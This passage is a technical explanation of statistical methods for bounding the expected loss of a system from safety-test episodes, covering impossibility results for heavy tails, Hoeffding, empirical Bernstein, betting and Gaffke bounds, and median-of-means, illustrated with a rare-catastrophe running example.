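The left side does not depend on ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so U is at least M with probability at least 1 − δ under the true distribution F. This holds for every M, so U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

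In the running example, suppose the planted loss has a probability of one in 10 million. A planted loss of 10 million raises the mean from 0.11 to 1.11, and a loss of 1 billion raises it to about 100. In both cases a test of 10,000 episodes has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the loss, because that chance depends on the loss's probability and not on its size.

Pass-or-fail tests have the same problem. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, note that without restrictions on the distribution, a one-sided test of a mean is no more likely to reject a false hypothesis than it is allowed to reject a true one. If a safety test passes any system with a mean loss of 1 or more at most 5 percent of the time, then it also passes a harmless system at most 5 percent of the time. This is because the harmless system's results are almost always identical to those of a system that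 causes a loss of 10 billion once in 10 billion episodes, which has a mean loss of 1.

Any method that always gives a finite bound must therefore fail badly for some distributions. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) points out that if an interval is certain to be finite under even one distribution, its worst-case coverage is zero. The normal bound's 63 percent coverage in the running example is far from the worst case. If the rare loss were 1,000,000 with probability one in 10 million, it would still add 0.1 to the mean but would appear in only 0.1 percent of tests, so coverage would fall to about 0.1 percent.

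### Lower bounds without a tail assumption

A rare event can raise the mean of a nonnegative loss without limit but can lower it only slightly. If the mean is μ, mixing in an event of probability ε cannot reduce it below (1 − ε)μ. This is why a valid lower bound requires no assumption about the tail.

Suppose that the mean loss is at most m, and fix a number t between 0 and 1 before the test. For each loss X, compute 1 − t + tX/m. This number is never negative, and its expected value is 1 − t + tμ/m, which is at most 1. Because the episodes are independent, the expected value of a product of such terms is the product of their expected values, so

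$$W(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-t+\frac{tX_i}{m}\right)\quad\text{satisfies}\quad E[W(m)]\le 1 .$$

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable with an expected value of at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, W(m) therefore reaches 20 in at most 5 percent of tests if the mean loss is at most m. When W(m) reaches 20, evaluators can reject m as too low. Since W(m) falls as m rises, the largest m they can reject is a valid 95 percent lower bound on the mean.

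For example, suppose that 97 of 100 episodes are harmless and three have a loss of 400, and that the evaluators chose t = 0.01 in advance. To find out whether the mean loss exceeds 1, they set m = 1. Each harmless episode contributes a factor of 0.99 and each harmful one a factor of 0.99 + 4 = 4.99. The product is

$$0.99^{97}\times 4.99^{3}\approx 0.377\times 124.3\approx 46.9 .$$

This is above 20, so the evaluators can conclude that the mean loss exceeds 1. Repeating the calculation for larger values of m gives a lower bound of about 1.45. This bound is conservative, since the sample mean is 12, but it is valid however large the unsampled losses are.

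Election auditors use related methods to check vote counts. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) credits two of them to Harold Kaplan. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) explains that one of these, the Kaplan-Markov method, applies Markov's inequality to a product of observations divided by their expected values. This corresponds to t = 1, which would be useless in most safety tests because a single harmless episode would make the product zero.

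The choice of t affects how quickly evaluators can detect a high mean. A lemma in *On E-Backtesting* (2026), a paper on checking financial risk forecasts, implies that whenever the true mean exceeds m, some value of t makes the logarithm of each factor positive on average. With that t, the product grows exponentially in the long run, so a large enough test will almost certainly reject m. When the harm is rare, the test can need to be very large. In the running example, with m = 0.05 and t = 0.0001, the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.00003 per episode on average. The product then takes around 100,000 episodes to reach 20, although the true mean is more than twice m.

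To use Markov's inequality, evaluators have to fix t in advance, because choosing the best t afterwards can push the expected value of the product above 1. Zhu and Duchi proved that the 5 percent error limit still holds when t is chosen afterwards, if the draws are independent and come from one distribution. Their proof settled a conjecture from 2003. In the example with three losses of 400, using the best t for each m raises the lower bound from 1.45 to about 1.93. Zhu and Duchi also extended the Clopper-Pearson test to nonnegative losses of any size, and showed that evaluators can take the stronger of the two results without a further correction.

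A single extreme loss raises the lower bound far less than it raises the sample mean. With t = 0.001, if a test in the running example finds 99 losses of 1 and none larger, the lower bound is about 0.007. Adding one loss of 1,000 makes the sample mean 11 times higher but raises the lower bound only to about 0.011, because one such event could be bad luck.

Evaluators can therefore prove from test data alone that a system's mean loss is above a given limit, but not that it is below one. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the harmful behavior rate is possible because a yes-or-no outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, has a known maximum. Losses with a known maximum can be bounded too. If no loss X exceeds B, then B − X is nonnegative, and a lower bound on its mean gives an upper bound on μ.

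### Why a finite maximum is not enough

The theorem holds even if real harms are always finite, because the proof never uses an infinite loss. The planted loss h is a finite number, so if F has a maximum, G does too. The theorem therefore still applies when evaluators consider only distributions with a maximum, as long as they don't say what the maximum is.

The proof stops working when evaluators state a *range cap* B, an assumed largest possible loss in one episode. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, explain that a known range violates the second condition of the 1956 theorem, because the mean can no longer be any number. In the proof above, the size of the planted loss, h, can no longer exceed B, so the loss needs a substantial probability to raise the mean by much. With a cap of 1,000, a planted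 loss must have a probability of at least about 0.001 to raise the mean in the running example by 1. A test of 10,000 episodes would miss a loss with that probability only about once in 22,000 tries.

Any certificate based on B is only as good as the number chosen. Suppose that a test of n episodes finds no harm at all. A system that causes a loss of B with probability p, and otherwise no loss, produces this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is above δ, a valid upper bound cannot be lower than the system's mean, pB. After a harmless test, every valid bound must therefore be at least

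$$B\left(1-\delta^{1/n}\right)\approx\frac{3B}{n}.$$

For 10,000 episodes, this is 0.3 if the cap B is 1,000 and 300 if B is a million. At $100 per unit, the lowest limit the same clean test can support is $30 per episode with the first cap and $30,000 with the second.

The test results cannot show which cap is right. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) states that the 1956 argument also rules out upper bounds on the variance and on the largest possible value, since a planted loss can raise either without changing most samples. *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?* (Hawkins, 1997) shows that, for nonnegative data, no test of whether the mean is finite can be certain to stop and also give the right answer with arbitrarily high probability, even if the analyst can keep collecting observations.

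The planted distributions in the proof may seem contrived, and evaluators may have good reasons to dismiss them for a particular system. Those reasons amount to an assumption about the tail, which evaluators need to state so that others can check it.

A cap on the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, can replace the range cap. Bates and colleagues combine such a cap, c, with an inequality from Pinelis and Utev to get an upper bound that is finite only if n is greater than (c² + 1)ln(1/δ). In the running example σ/μ is about 91, so even evaluators who knew it exactly would need about 24,800 episodes for a finite bound. When c is unknown, Bates and colleagues suggest varying it to see how the bound changes or estimating it from the sample. Estimating it gave valid coverage in their simulations but would not be safe here. In a test with no loss of 1,000, the sample coefficient of variation is about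 10, which gives an upper bound of 0.013, about an eighth of the true mean.

### Estimators with an unknown margin of error

Some estimators of a mean work well despite heavy tails and do not require knowledge of σ. Median-of-means, for example, divides the losses into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Such methods may seem to contradict the theorem, because they come with guarantees for every distribution with a finite variance. A typical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate $\hat\mu$ satisfies

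$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\;\le\;C\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is a fixed constant. Evaluators can compute the estimate without knowing σ, but they cannot compute the right-hand side. The guarantee shows that the error is small relative to σ, which may itself be enormous.

In the running example σ is 10, so with 10,000 episodes the right-hand side is 0.17C. If the rare loss is instead 1,000,000 with probability one in 10 million, the mean is the same but σ is about 316, and the right-hand side is 5.5C. The two systems look alike in tests where the rare loss doesn't occur, so evaluators can't determine from such a test which margin applies. Replacing σ with the sample standard deviation brings back the problem with the normal bound, because without the rare loss the sample standard deviation is about 0.1 for both systems.

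Bahadur and Savage proved a general version of this result, which Chen sets out. For any estimator, no number computed from the sample can be guaranteed to exceed the estimator's expected error with even a small fixed probability under every distribution. If such a number existed, adding a suitable multiple of it to the estimate would give a finite upper bound on the mean whose coverage stayed above a fixed positive level for every distribution, which the theorem rules out. Evaluators must therefore assume a limit on σ to turn a robust estimate into an upper confidence bound, and if that limit is too low, the bound may be too low as well.

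## Bounds when the largest possible loss is known

If evaluators can state a range cap B on the loss in one episode, they can compute a valid upper bound on the mean loss. In the running example, suppose they know that no loss exceeds 1,000 and set B = 1,000. If the cap is right, each method below has coverage of at least 95 percent at every sample size. After 10,000 harmless episodes, no valid method can give an upper bound below about 0.30, and some give much higher bounds.

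### Hoeffding's bound

The simplest bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

$$U=\bar X+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The derivation follows the same route as the lower bound for nonnegative losses, where evaluators multiply one factor per episode and apply Markov's inequality to the product. Hoeffding proved that for any fixed number a > 0, the factor

$$\exp\!\left(a\,\frac{\mu-X}{B}-\frac{a^2}{8}\right)$$

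has an expected value of at most 1 when X lies between 0 and B. The product over n independent episodes therefore reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mu<\bar X+B\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{a\,n}+\frac a8\right).$$

The choice a = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives Hoeffding's bound.

With B = 1,000 and a sample of 10,000 episodes, the margin is 12.24, more than 100 times the true mean of 0.1099. The margin is this large because the formula uses only the mean from the sample, so it has to hold for the most variable loss the cap allows. That loss is 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 500, compared with 10 in the running example.

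### The empirical Bernstein bound

A bound can be much tighter if it uses the spread of the observed losses. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound of this kind for losses between 0 and 1. Scaled to a cap of B, it is

$$U=\bar X+s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where s is the sample standard deviation. The proof combines two inequalities, each with an error probability of δ/2. To shorten the formulas, write L for ln(2/δ), which is about 3.69 when δ is 0.05.

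The first is Bennett's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but uses the true standard deviation σ:

$$\mu\le\bar X+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}+\frac{BL}{3n}.$$

Evaluators don't know σ, so Maurer and Pontil proved a second inequality that limits how far σ can lie above s:

$$\sigma\le s+B\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n-1}} .$$

This bound holds because a loss that adds a lot to σ must be either large or frequent. The cap limits how large it can be, and a frequent loss would probably have appeared in the test. In the running example, the second term is about 27, so even if a test finds only zeros and ones, the upper bound on σ is still about 27, well above the true value of 10.

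Substituting the second inequality into the first produces an extra term of about 2BL/n. Adding this to the BL/(3n) already in Bennett's inequality gives the last term of the bound, with its factor of 7/3, so six-sevenths of that term comes from uncertainty about σ.

The middle term corresponds to the margin in the normal bound and is about 1.65 times as large. The last term, which has no counterpart in the normal bound, allows for losses that the test has not yet produced. It doesn't depend on the observed losses, so it doesn't shrink when the sample contains no extreme loss and s is misleadingly small.

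| | No loss of 1,000 | One loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Middle term | 0.003 | 0.272 |
| Last term | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Upper bound | 0.87 | 1.24 |

Both bounds are above the true mean. In the 37 percent of tests with no loss of 1,000, the normal bound is 0.0115, and almost all of the difference comes from the last term.

The last term shrinks as 1/n and the middle term as 1/√n, so the last term matters most in small tests. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that this term can make the empirical Bernstein bound looser than Hoeffding's at moderate sample sizes. With the two formulas above and δ = 0.05, the last term alone exceeds Hoeffding's entire margin in any test of up to 51 episodes, whatever the variance.

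Even at 10,000 episodes, the last term is nearly three times 0.30, the smallest value any valid bound can take after a harmless test. Most of this excess arises because the proof replaces several quantities with simpler, larger ones.

### Betting against a candidate mean

A tighter approach is to test every candidate value of the mean separately. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe each test as a game. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that losses will average less than a candidate mean m. If the bettor makes a lot of money, m is probably too high. For an upper bound, the procedure is:

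1. Choose a candidate mean m and set the capital to 1.
2. Before each episode, choose a share c of the capital to stake, between 0 and 1, using only the losses from earlier episodes.
3. After the episode, multiply the capital by $1-c+c\,\dfrac{B-X}{B-m}$, where X is the new loss.
4. If the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05, reject m.
5. Repeat for other values of m. The smallest rejected value is the upper bound.

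A harmless episode multiplies the stake by B/(B − m), which is a small gain, and a loss of B wipes the stake out. If the mean loss is m, the multiplier (B − X)/(B − m) has expected value 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. If the mean is higher, the bettor loses on average. In both cases the capital reaches 20 with probability at most 5 percent. This is the earlier lower bound for nonnegative losses, applied to B − X.

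Suppose that every episode is harmless and the bettor always stakes everything. After n episodes the capital is (B/(B − m))ⁿ, which reaches 1/δ when

$$m=B\left(1-\delta^{1/n}\right).$$

The bound is B, the largest possible loss, times the exact binomial bound on the rate. For 10,000 episodes and B = 1,000, it is 0.30, and no valid bound can be lower.

Staking everything is risky because one loss of 1,000 permanently reduces the capital to zero. A bettor who always stakes half gets a bound of 0.61 in a test with 99 ordinary losses and no extreme one. An extreme loss halves the capital, which raises the bound only to 0.75. The corresponding empirical Bernstein bounds are higher, at 0.87 and 1.24.

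Hoeffding's factor has an expected value of at most 1, and often less, which makes the bound looser. The betting factor avoids this source of looseness because its expected value is exactly 1 when m is the true mean.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the stake during the test, betting more when the variance estimated from earlier losses is low. By default they cap the stake at half or three-quarters of the capital. Bates and colleagues adapted the method to give a one-sided upper bound and allowed stakes of nearly all the capital. Their version begins with a deliberately high guess of the variance, so the bets start small, and they grow as harmless episodes accumulate.

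With adaptive stakes, the bound depends on the order of the losses. In the running example, with the ordinary losses spread evenly, the version of Bates and colleagues gives a bound of about 0.32 if no extreme loss occurs. A single extreme loss raises the bound to 0.39 if it comes in the 100th episode, when stakes are still moderate, and to 1.04 if it comes in the 1,000th. If it comes in the 5,000th, the bound is 0.64, because by then the capital has already reached 20 for every candidate above 0.64. All of these bounds are valid, but it is awkward that reordering the same losses can change the result so much.

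Evaluators can avoid dependence on the order of the losses by shuffling them many times and averaging the final capital over the shuffles. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's experience, this neither helped nor hurt. Fixing the stake in advance also makes the final capital independent of the order.

### Checking the bound during the test

Most confidence bounds are guaranteed to hold only if evaluators fix the number of episodes in advance. If they instead compute an ordinary 95 percent bound after each batch and stop as soon as it is low enough, each batch gives the bound another chance to be wrong, and coverage can fall below 95 percent.

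The betting bound doesn't have this problem. Suppose the true mean is m or higher and the bettor quits on reaching a capital of 20. In a game with fair or unfavorable odds, the bettor's expected capital can't exceed 1, whatever rule the bettor uses for quitting. The bettor therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole history of the capital, whereas Markov's inequality covers its value at one fixed time.

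Evaluators can therefore check the bound after every episode, stop early, or extend the test if the result is unclear. They can also keep the lowest bound so far. For example, if they need a bound of 1 and stake everything, they can stop after 2,995 harmless episodes. The shuffled version doesn't allow this flexibility, because averaging over different orders requires a complete set of losses.

The betting bound also allows losses to depend on each other, but each loss must have expected value μ given all the earlier ones. The distribution of the losses may otherwise change during the test. The condition fails if the system's expected loss rises or falls during the test, since there is then no single mean to bound.

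### Comparisons in simulations

Bates and colleagues simulated losses between 0 and 1 to compare Hoeffding's bound, the empirical Bernstein bound, their betting bound and a bound they call Hoeffding-Bentkus. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound uses the smaller of two upper limits on the probability that the sample mean is at or below the observed value. One limit is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The other, due to Bentkus, is e ≈ 2.718 times the corresponding probability for a binomial variable with the same mean.

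Bates and colleagues found that the betting bound came closest to the true mean for every beta distribution they tried. For 0-or-1 losses, it was about as close as the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. They therefore recommend the betting bound for losses with a known maximum, except 0-or-1 losses, for which they recommend the exact binomial bound. Jain and colleagues used related methods to bound the error of numerical integrals and found that betting intervals were usually narrower than empirical Bernstein intervals.

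The recommendation does not establish which bound is best for rare disasters. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound uses only the sample mean, which is a serious disadvantage when losses vary little around a moderate value. In the running example, however, nearly all the variance comes from a loss that is either 0 or at the cap, so the problem is almost binomial. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is then 0.34 if the sample contains no extreme loss and 0.59 if it contains one, which is better than the bound from betting half the capital each time.

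Bates and colleagues also give rough guidance on sample size. They count a test as large enough when its bound is within 10 percent of the true mean, and they estimate that about 10,000 observations are enough for a mean of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is too optimistic for losses that are either 0 or 1. A sample of that size contains about 10 events, and even the exact 90 percent upper bound for 10 events is 54 percent above the observed rate. The mean in the running example is only 0.00011 on the same scale, which is lower than any mean they simulated.

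### The generalized binomial test

Two other methods extend the exact binomial bound to losses of any size up to the cap B. One is Zhu and Duchi's test for nonnegative data, which gives an upper bound on the mean loss when applied to B − X, where X is the loss.

For a candidate mean m, let x_i = (B − X_i)/(B − m). This is above 1 when the loss is below m, and below 1 when the loss is above m. A bettor who stakes the same share t in every episode ends the test with a capital of

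$$E(t)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+t(x_i-1)\bigr).$$

A positive t is a bet that the mean is below m, as before, and a negative t is a bet that it is above m. Zhu and Duchi noticed that when the data take only two values, 0 and some larger number, a ratio of two integrals of this product gives the exact binomial probability. They then used the same ratio for other data:

$$T(m)=\frac{\displaystyle\int_{-1/(x_{\max}-1)}^{0}E_{-j}(t)\,dt}{\displaystyle\int_{-1/(x_{\max}-1)}^{1}E_{-j}(t)\,dt}.$$

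Here x_max is the largest x value, which must be above 1, and E₋ⱼ is the product without that observation. The ratio is small when bets that the mean is below m would have earned far more than bets that it is above m. Evaluators reject m if T(m) is at most δ, and the smallest rejected m is the upper bound.

In the running example, the new test gives a bound of 0.31 without an extreme loss and 0.48 with one. Betting with the best fixed stake, chosen after seeing the losses, gives 0.31 and 0.58. Zhu and Duchi proved that this method is valid. They also proved that the new test, unlike the best-stake test, has the greatest possible power in large samples against means close to the one being tested. In their experiments, the new test was substantially more powerful than an empirical Bernstein method or betting with stakes set during the test.

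### Gaffke's interval

The other, older method uses a test for the mean of nonnegative data that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. He conjectured that the test was valid at every sample size, and Vlassis and Thomas proved this in 2026. Their proof also established the coverage of a confidence interval based on the test.

To compute the upper bound, evaluators add one imaginary episode with a loss of B, the largest possible loss, to the n real ones. They then draw random weights for the n + 1 losses, with every set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1 equally likely, and compute the weighted average loss. They repeat the draw and the calculation many times and use the 95th percentile of the averages as the upper bound.

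The imaginary loss makes the bound allow for a disaster the test missed. If the test in the running example finds no extreme loss, the 95th percentile of the imaginary episode's weight is about 3 in 10,000. Multiplying that weight by the loss of 1,000 gives 0.30, and the ordinary losses add 0.01, for a bound of 0.31. If the test finds one extreme loss, both that loss and the imaginary one are 1,000. The 95th percentile of their combined weight is about 4.74 in 10,000, which raises the bound to 0.48.

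These figures match those from the generalized binomial test because the extreme loss behaves almost like a yes-or-no event. Both bounds are close to 1,000 times the Clopper-Pearson bound on the rate of extreme losses, plus 0.01 for ordinary losses. When every loss is either 0 or B, Gaffke's bound is exactly B times the Clopper-Pearson bound.

The table gives the bounds for the running example when the test finds 99 ordinary losses.

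| Method | No loss of 1,000 | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 12.25 | 12.35 | 12.45 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Betting half the capital | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gaffke | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

All of the bounds are above the true mean of 0.11, so coverage is 100 percent. This is unavoidable because the same sample could easily have come from a more dangerous system. If the extreme loss were 2.5 times as likely, the mean would be 0.26, and the extreme loss would still not appear in 8 percent of tests.

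Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, proved that in large samples Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval, so its guarantee eventually adds no width. The empirical Bernstein margin, by contrast, remains about 1.65 times the normal margin however large the test is. They also showed that for any sample, Gaffke's test gives at least as much evidence against a candidate mean as betting with the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight.

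"Inadmissible" in their title means another valid method is never worse and sometimes better. They found such a method for samples of two. For larger samples, their improvement applies only when all but at most two of the rescaled observations are exactly 1, and it may not change the bound. Inadmissibility is therefore no reason to avoid Gaffke's interval, which was the shortest in every setting they simulated.

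Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared intervals for data that can take only a few known values, such as harm graded in severity tiers. He calculated exact coverage for the values 0, 0.5 and 1 by listing every possible outcome for each distribution in a grid of 3,321. The table gives his results for two-sided 95 percent intervals with 30 observations.

| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
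|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.251 |

The betting figure is slightly below 95 percent only because of approximations in the calculation. Student's t gives somewhat shorter intervals than Gaffke's method, but for some distributions its intervals miss the true mean more than two-thirds of the time. Abraham also published software that computes Gaffke's interval from the number of episodes in each tier. It runs in less than a millisecond at any sample size, so evaluators don't need to simulate the random weights.

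The proof of Gaffke's bound requires independent losses and a test length fixed in advance, so the bound can't replace betting when evaluators want to stop early. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) covers episodes with different mean losses, which arise when evaluators run a fixed list of prompts. In that case, Gaffke's lower bound is guaranteed for the largest mean, not for the average of the means. An upper bound made the same way is guaranteed only for the smallest mean, which is of little use for safety. Evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing every prompt at random from one distribution. If they need a fixed list, they can use the empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil proved for the average of differing means.

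### If the cap is too low

All of these guarantees depend on the cap. Suppose evaluators of the system in the running example believe that no episode can cause a loss above 100, but the true maximum is 1,000. If their test has no extreme loss, they get the following bounds.

| Method | B = 1,000 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 12.25 | 1.23 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.87 | 0.099 |
| Gaffke | 0.31 | 0.040 |

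The true mean is 0.1099. With the lower cap, the empirical Bernstein bound is slightly below that, and Gaffke's bound is little more than a third of it. Hoeffding's bound is still high enough, but only because it was so loose to begin with, and a tighter method leaves less room for a mistake in the cap.

In the other 63 percent of tests, at least one loss of 1,000 occurs, so the evaluators know that the cap is wrong and that they have to discard the bound. But in every test without such a loss, they have no reason to doubt the cap, and Gaffke's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound are both below the true mean.

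Setting the cap too high is safer than setting it too low, but it loosens the bound. With B = 10,000, Gaffke's bound in a test without an extreme loss is about 3.0, or 27 times the true mean, so evaluators may reject an acceptable system.

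## Median-of-means

Evaluators who cannot name the largest possible loss may still be able to assume that the variance of losses is at most some σ². A single loss can then be of any size, but very large losses must be very rare. If σ is at most 10, for example, the probability that an episode's loss is 10,000 or more above the mean is at most one in a million. Median-of-means is a simple way to turn a variance cap into an upper bound, and its margin grows only slowly as evaluators demand more confidence.

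### Chebyshev and sub-Gaussian margins

The sample mean has a guarantee under a variance cap too, from Chebyshev's inequality. A random variable lies t or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². The standard deviation of the sample mean is σ/√n, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\bar X-\mu|\;\le\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}} .$$

For normally distributed data, the margin is much smaller, of order σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), and is called the *sub-Gaussian margin*. Both margins shrink as 1/√n, but lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies the Chebyshev margin by 22 and the sub-Gaussian margin by less than 2.

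A better analysis of the sample mean would not close this gap. *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2013) cites Olivier Catoni's result that for every δ below about 0.18, some distribution makes the sample mean almost as inaccurate as Chebyshev's inequality allows. For example, suppose the loss in each episode is 4,472 with probability one in 200,000 and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is 10, so the Chebyshev margin for 10,000 episodes is 0.447. The large loss appears in about 5 percent of tests of that size, and one occurrence makes the sample mean about 0.42 too high. Because losses are never negative, the largest errors of this kind are overestimates, which are less dangerous than underestimates in a safety test.

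Other estimators can do better than the sample mean, but none can beat the sub-Gaussian order for every distribution with a given variance. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) proved this limit in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, and Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that the proof needs only two distributions. In a version for losses, two systems each have a loss of c in almost every episode, but with probability p the first instead has a loss of 2c and the second a loss of 0. Their means are c + pc and c − pc, and both have standard deviation σ = c√(p(1 − p)).

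With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, a test of either system shows only losses of c. Any estimator then gives the same number for both systems, and that number is at least pc away from one of the two means. If p is chosen to make (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ, then for that system the error is at least

$$pc=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\ge\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least δ. With σ = 10 and 10,000 episodes, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.17 at δ = 0.05.

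### The method and its proof

Median-of-means reaches the sub-Gaussian order for every distribution with a finite variance. The idea goes back at least to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin. The procedure is:

1. Choose δ and set the number of blocks k to 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Split the n losses at random into k blocks of m = n/k losses each.
3. Average the losses in each block.
4. Take the median of the k averages as the estimate $\hat\mu$.

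The proof has two steps. A block average has standard deviation σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. Call a block good if it does and bad if it does not. The median can miss μ by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks are bad, although on average no more than a quarter are. The blocks are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an excess to

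$$e^{-2k(1/4)^2}=e^{-k/8}.$$

With k = 8 ln(1/δ), this equals δ. Substituting m = n/k into 2σ/√m gives the guarantee, apart from rounding:

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta .$$

Adding the right-hand side to the estimate gives an upper confidence bound. Chebyshev's inequality gives loose bounds at high confidence, but here we only need it to show that each block's average is close to the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of many such averages is then a very reliable estimate.

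The number of blocks depends on δ, with 24 blocks for δ = 0.05 and 56 for δ = 0.001. Changing the confidence level therefore changes the estimate as well as the margin, so evaluators should fix δ before the test. Devroye and colleagues proved that some dependence on δ is unavoidable if evaluators assume only that the variance is finite, because no single estimate can then have a sub-Gaussian margin over a wide range of confidence levels.

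The method also works when the variance is infinite, provided that $M_r=E|X-\mu|^r$ is finite for some r between 1 and 2. Its margin is then of order

$$M_r^{1/r}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1-1/r},$$

and Devroye and colleagues showed that no estimator has a better rate. The cost in episodes rises steeply as r falls. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes when r = 2, eight times as many when r = 1.5 and 64 times as many when r = 1.2. Evaluators also need an assumed limit on $M_r$ in place of the limit on σ.

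### Twenty-four blocks in the running example

Suppose evaluators of the system in the running example correctly assume σ = 10. For δ = 0.05 they need 24 blocks, so they split 10,000 episodes into blocks of 416, with 16 episodes left over. A typical block contains four losses of 1 and no loss of 1,000, so its average is about 0.01. A block with one loss of 1,000 averages about 2.4, but only about 4 percent of blocks contain one. These large losses can affect the median only if they occur in at least 12 blocks, which happens less than once in 10 billion tests.

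The estimate is therefore about 0.01 in almost every test, and the margin is 2 × 10/√416 ≈ 0.98. The upper bound of 0.99 is valid but about nine times the true mean. About 99 percent of it comes from the assumed σ rather than the test results. The bound would stay at about 0.99 even if three episodes in three different blocks each had a loss of 1,000.

The number of blocks has little effect on the margin. Hsu and Sabato's version of the proof requires each block to be good with probability 5/6, which allows 14 blocks and a margin of 0.92. The proof by Devroye and colleagues uses only three blocks and gives 0.94. Even with three blocks, the median reflects no extreme loss in about 80 percent of tests.

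A plain sample mean does better here. With the same assumption about σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives it a margin of 0.45, less than half that of median-of-means. Median-of-means has the smaller margin only at higher confidence levels. The table compares the two margins with the lower limit from the two-system argument, for σ = 10 and 10,000 episodes.

| δ | Sample mean (Chebyshev) | Median-of-means | Lower limit for any estimator |
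|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 1.49 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 10.00 | 1.72 | 0.30 |

The two margins are equal at δ ≈ 0.006. Hsu and Sabato acknowledge that the large constants in their bounds limit the practical gains to very small δ. Catoni's estimator, which has a constant of about √2 instead of √32, largely avoids this problem.

### Why the estimate is too low

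The estimate of 0.01 is about an eleventh of the true mean, and repeating the test would not correct it, because the median of the block averages estimates the median of their distribution, which differs from the mean when the loss is skewed. Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, explains that averaging within blocks reduces this bias, because averages are more symmetric than single observations. The size of the reduction depends on the block size. The loss in the running example has a skewness of 100, and averages of 416 episodes still have a skewness of about 5. Nearly all of these averages are close to 0.01 and a few are near 2.4, so their median is 0.01 even though their mean is 0.11.

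When severe harm is rare, the median-of-means estimate nearly always errs by understating the expected loss, which is the dangerous direction. In the running example, a block needs about 6,900 episodes to have an even chance of containing a loss of 1,000. With 24 blocks, the test would need about 166,000 episodes before the median had an even chance of reflecting that loss.

Mean squared error, which statisticians often use to judge estimators, does not reveal this fault. In the running example, the sample mean has a mean squared error of 0.0100, all of it from chance variation. Median-of-means also has an error of about 0.0100, nearly all of it from bias. In smaller tests, median-of-means has a lower mean squared error than the sample mean, even though it leaves out the disaster almost every time.

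Orenstein's own method reduces the bias somewhat. It draws random weights for the losses many times, computes a weighted average each time and takes the median of these averages. With the setting Orenstein recommends, the weights have the same kind of distribution as in Gaffke's interval, but the method adds no imaginary loss at the cap. In the running example, the method gives about 0.08 if the test contains one extreme loss and about 0.01 if it contains none. In all 30 cases that Orenstein simulated with importance-weighted observations, the method had a lower mean squared error than the ordinary average but a larger bias.

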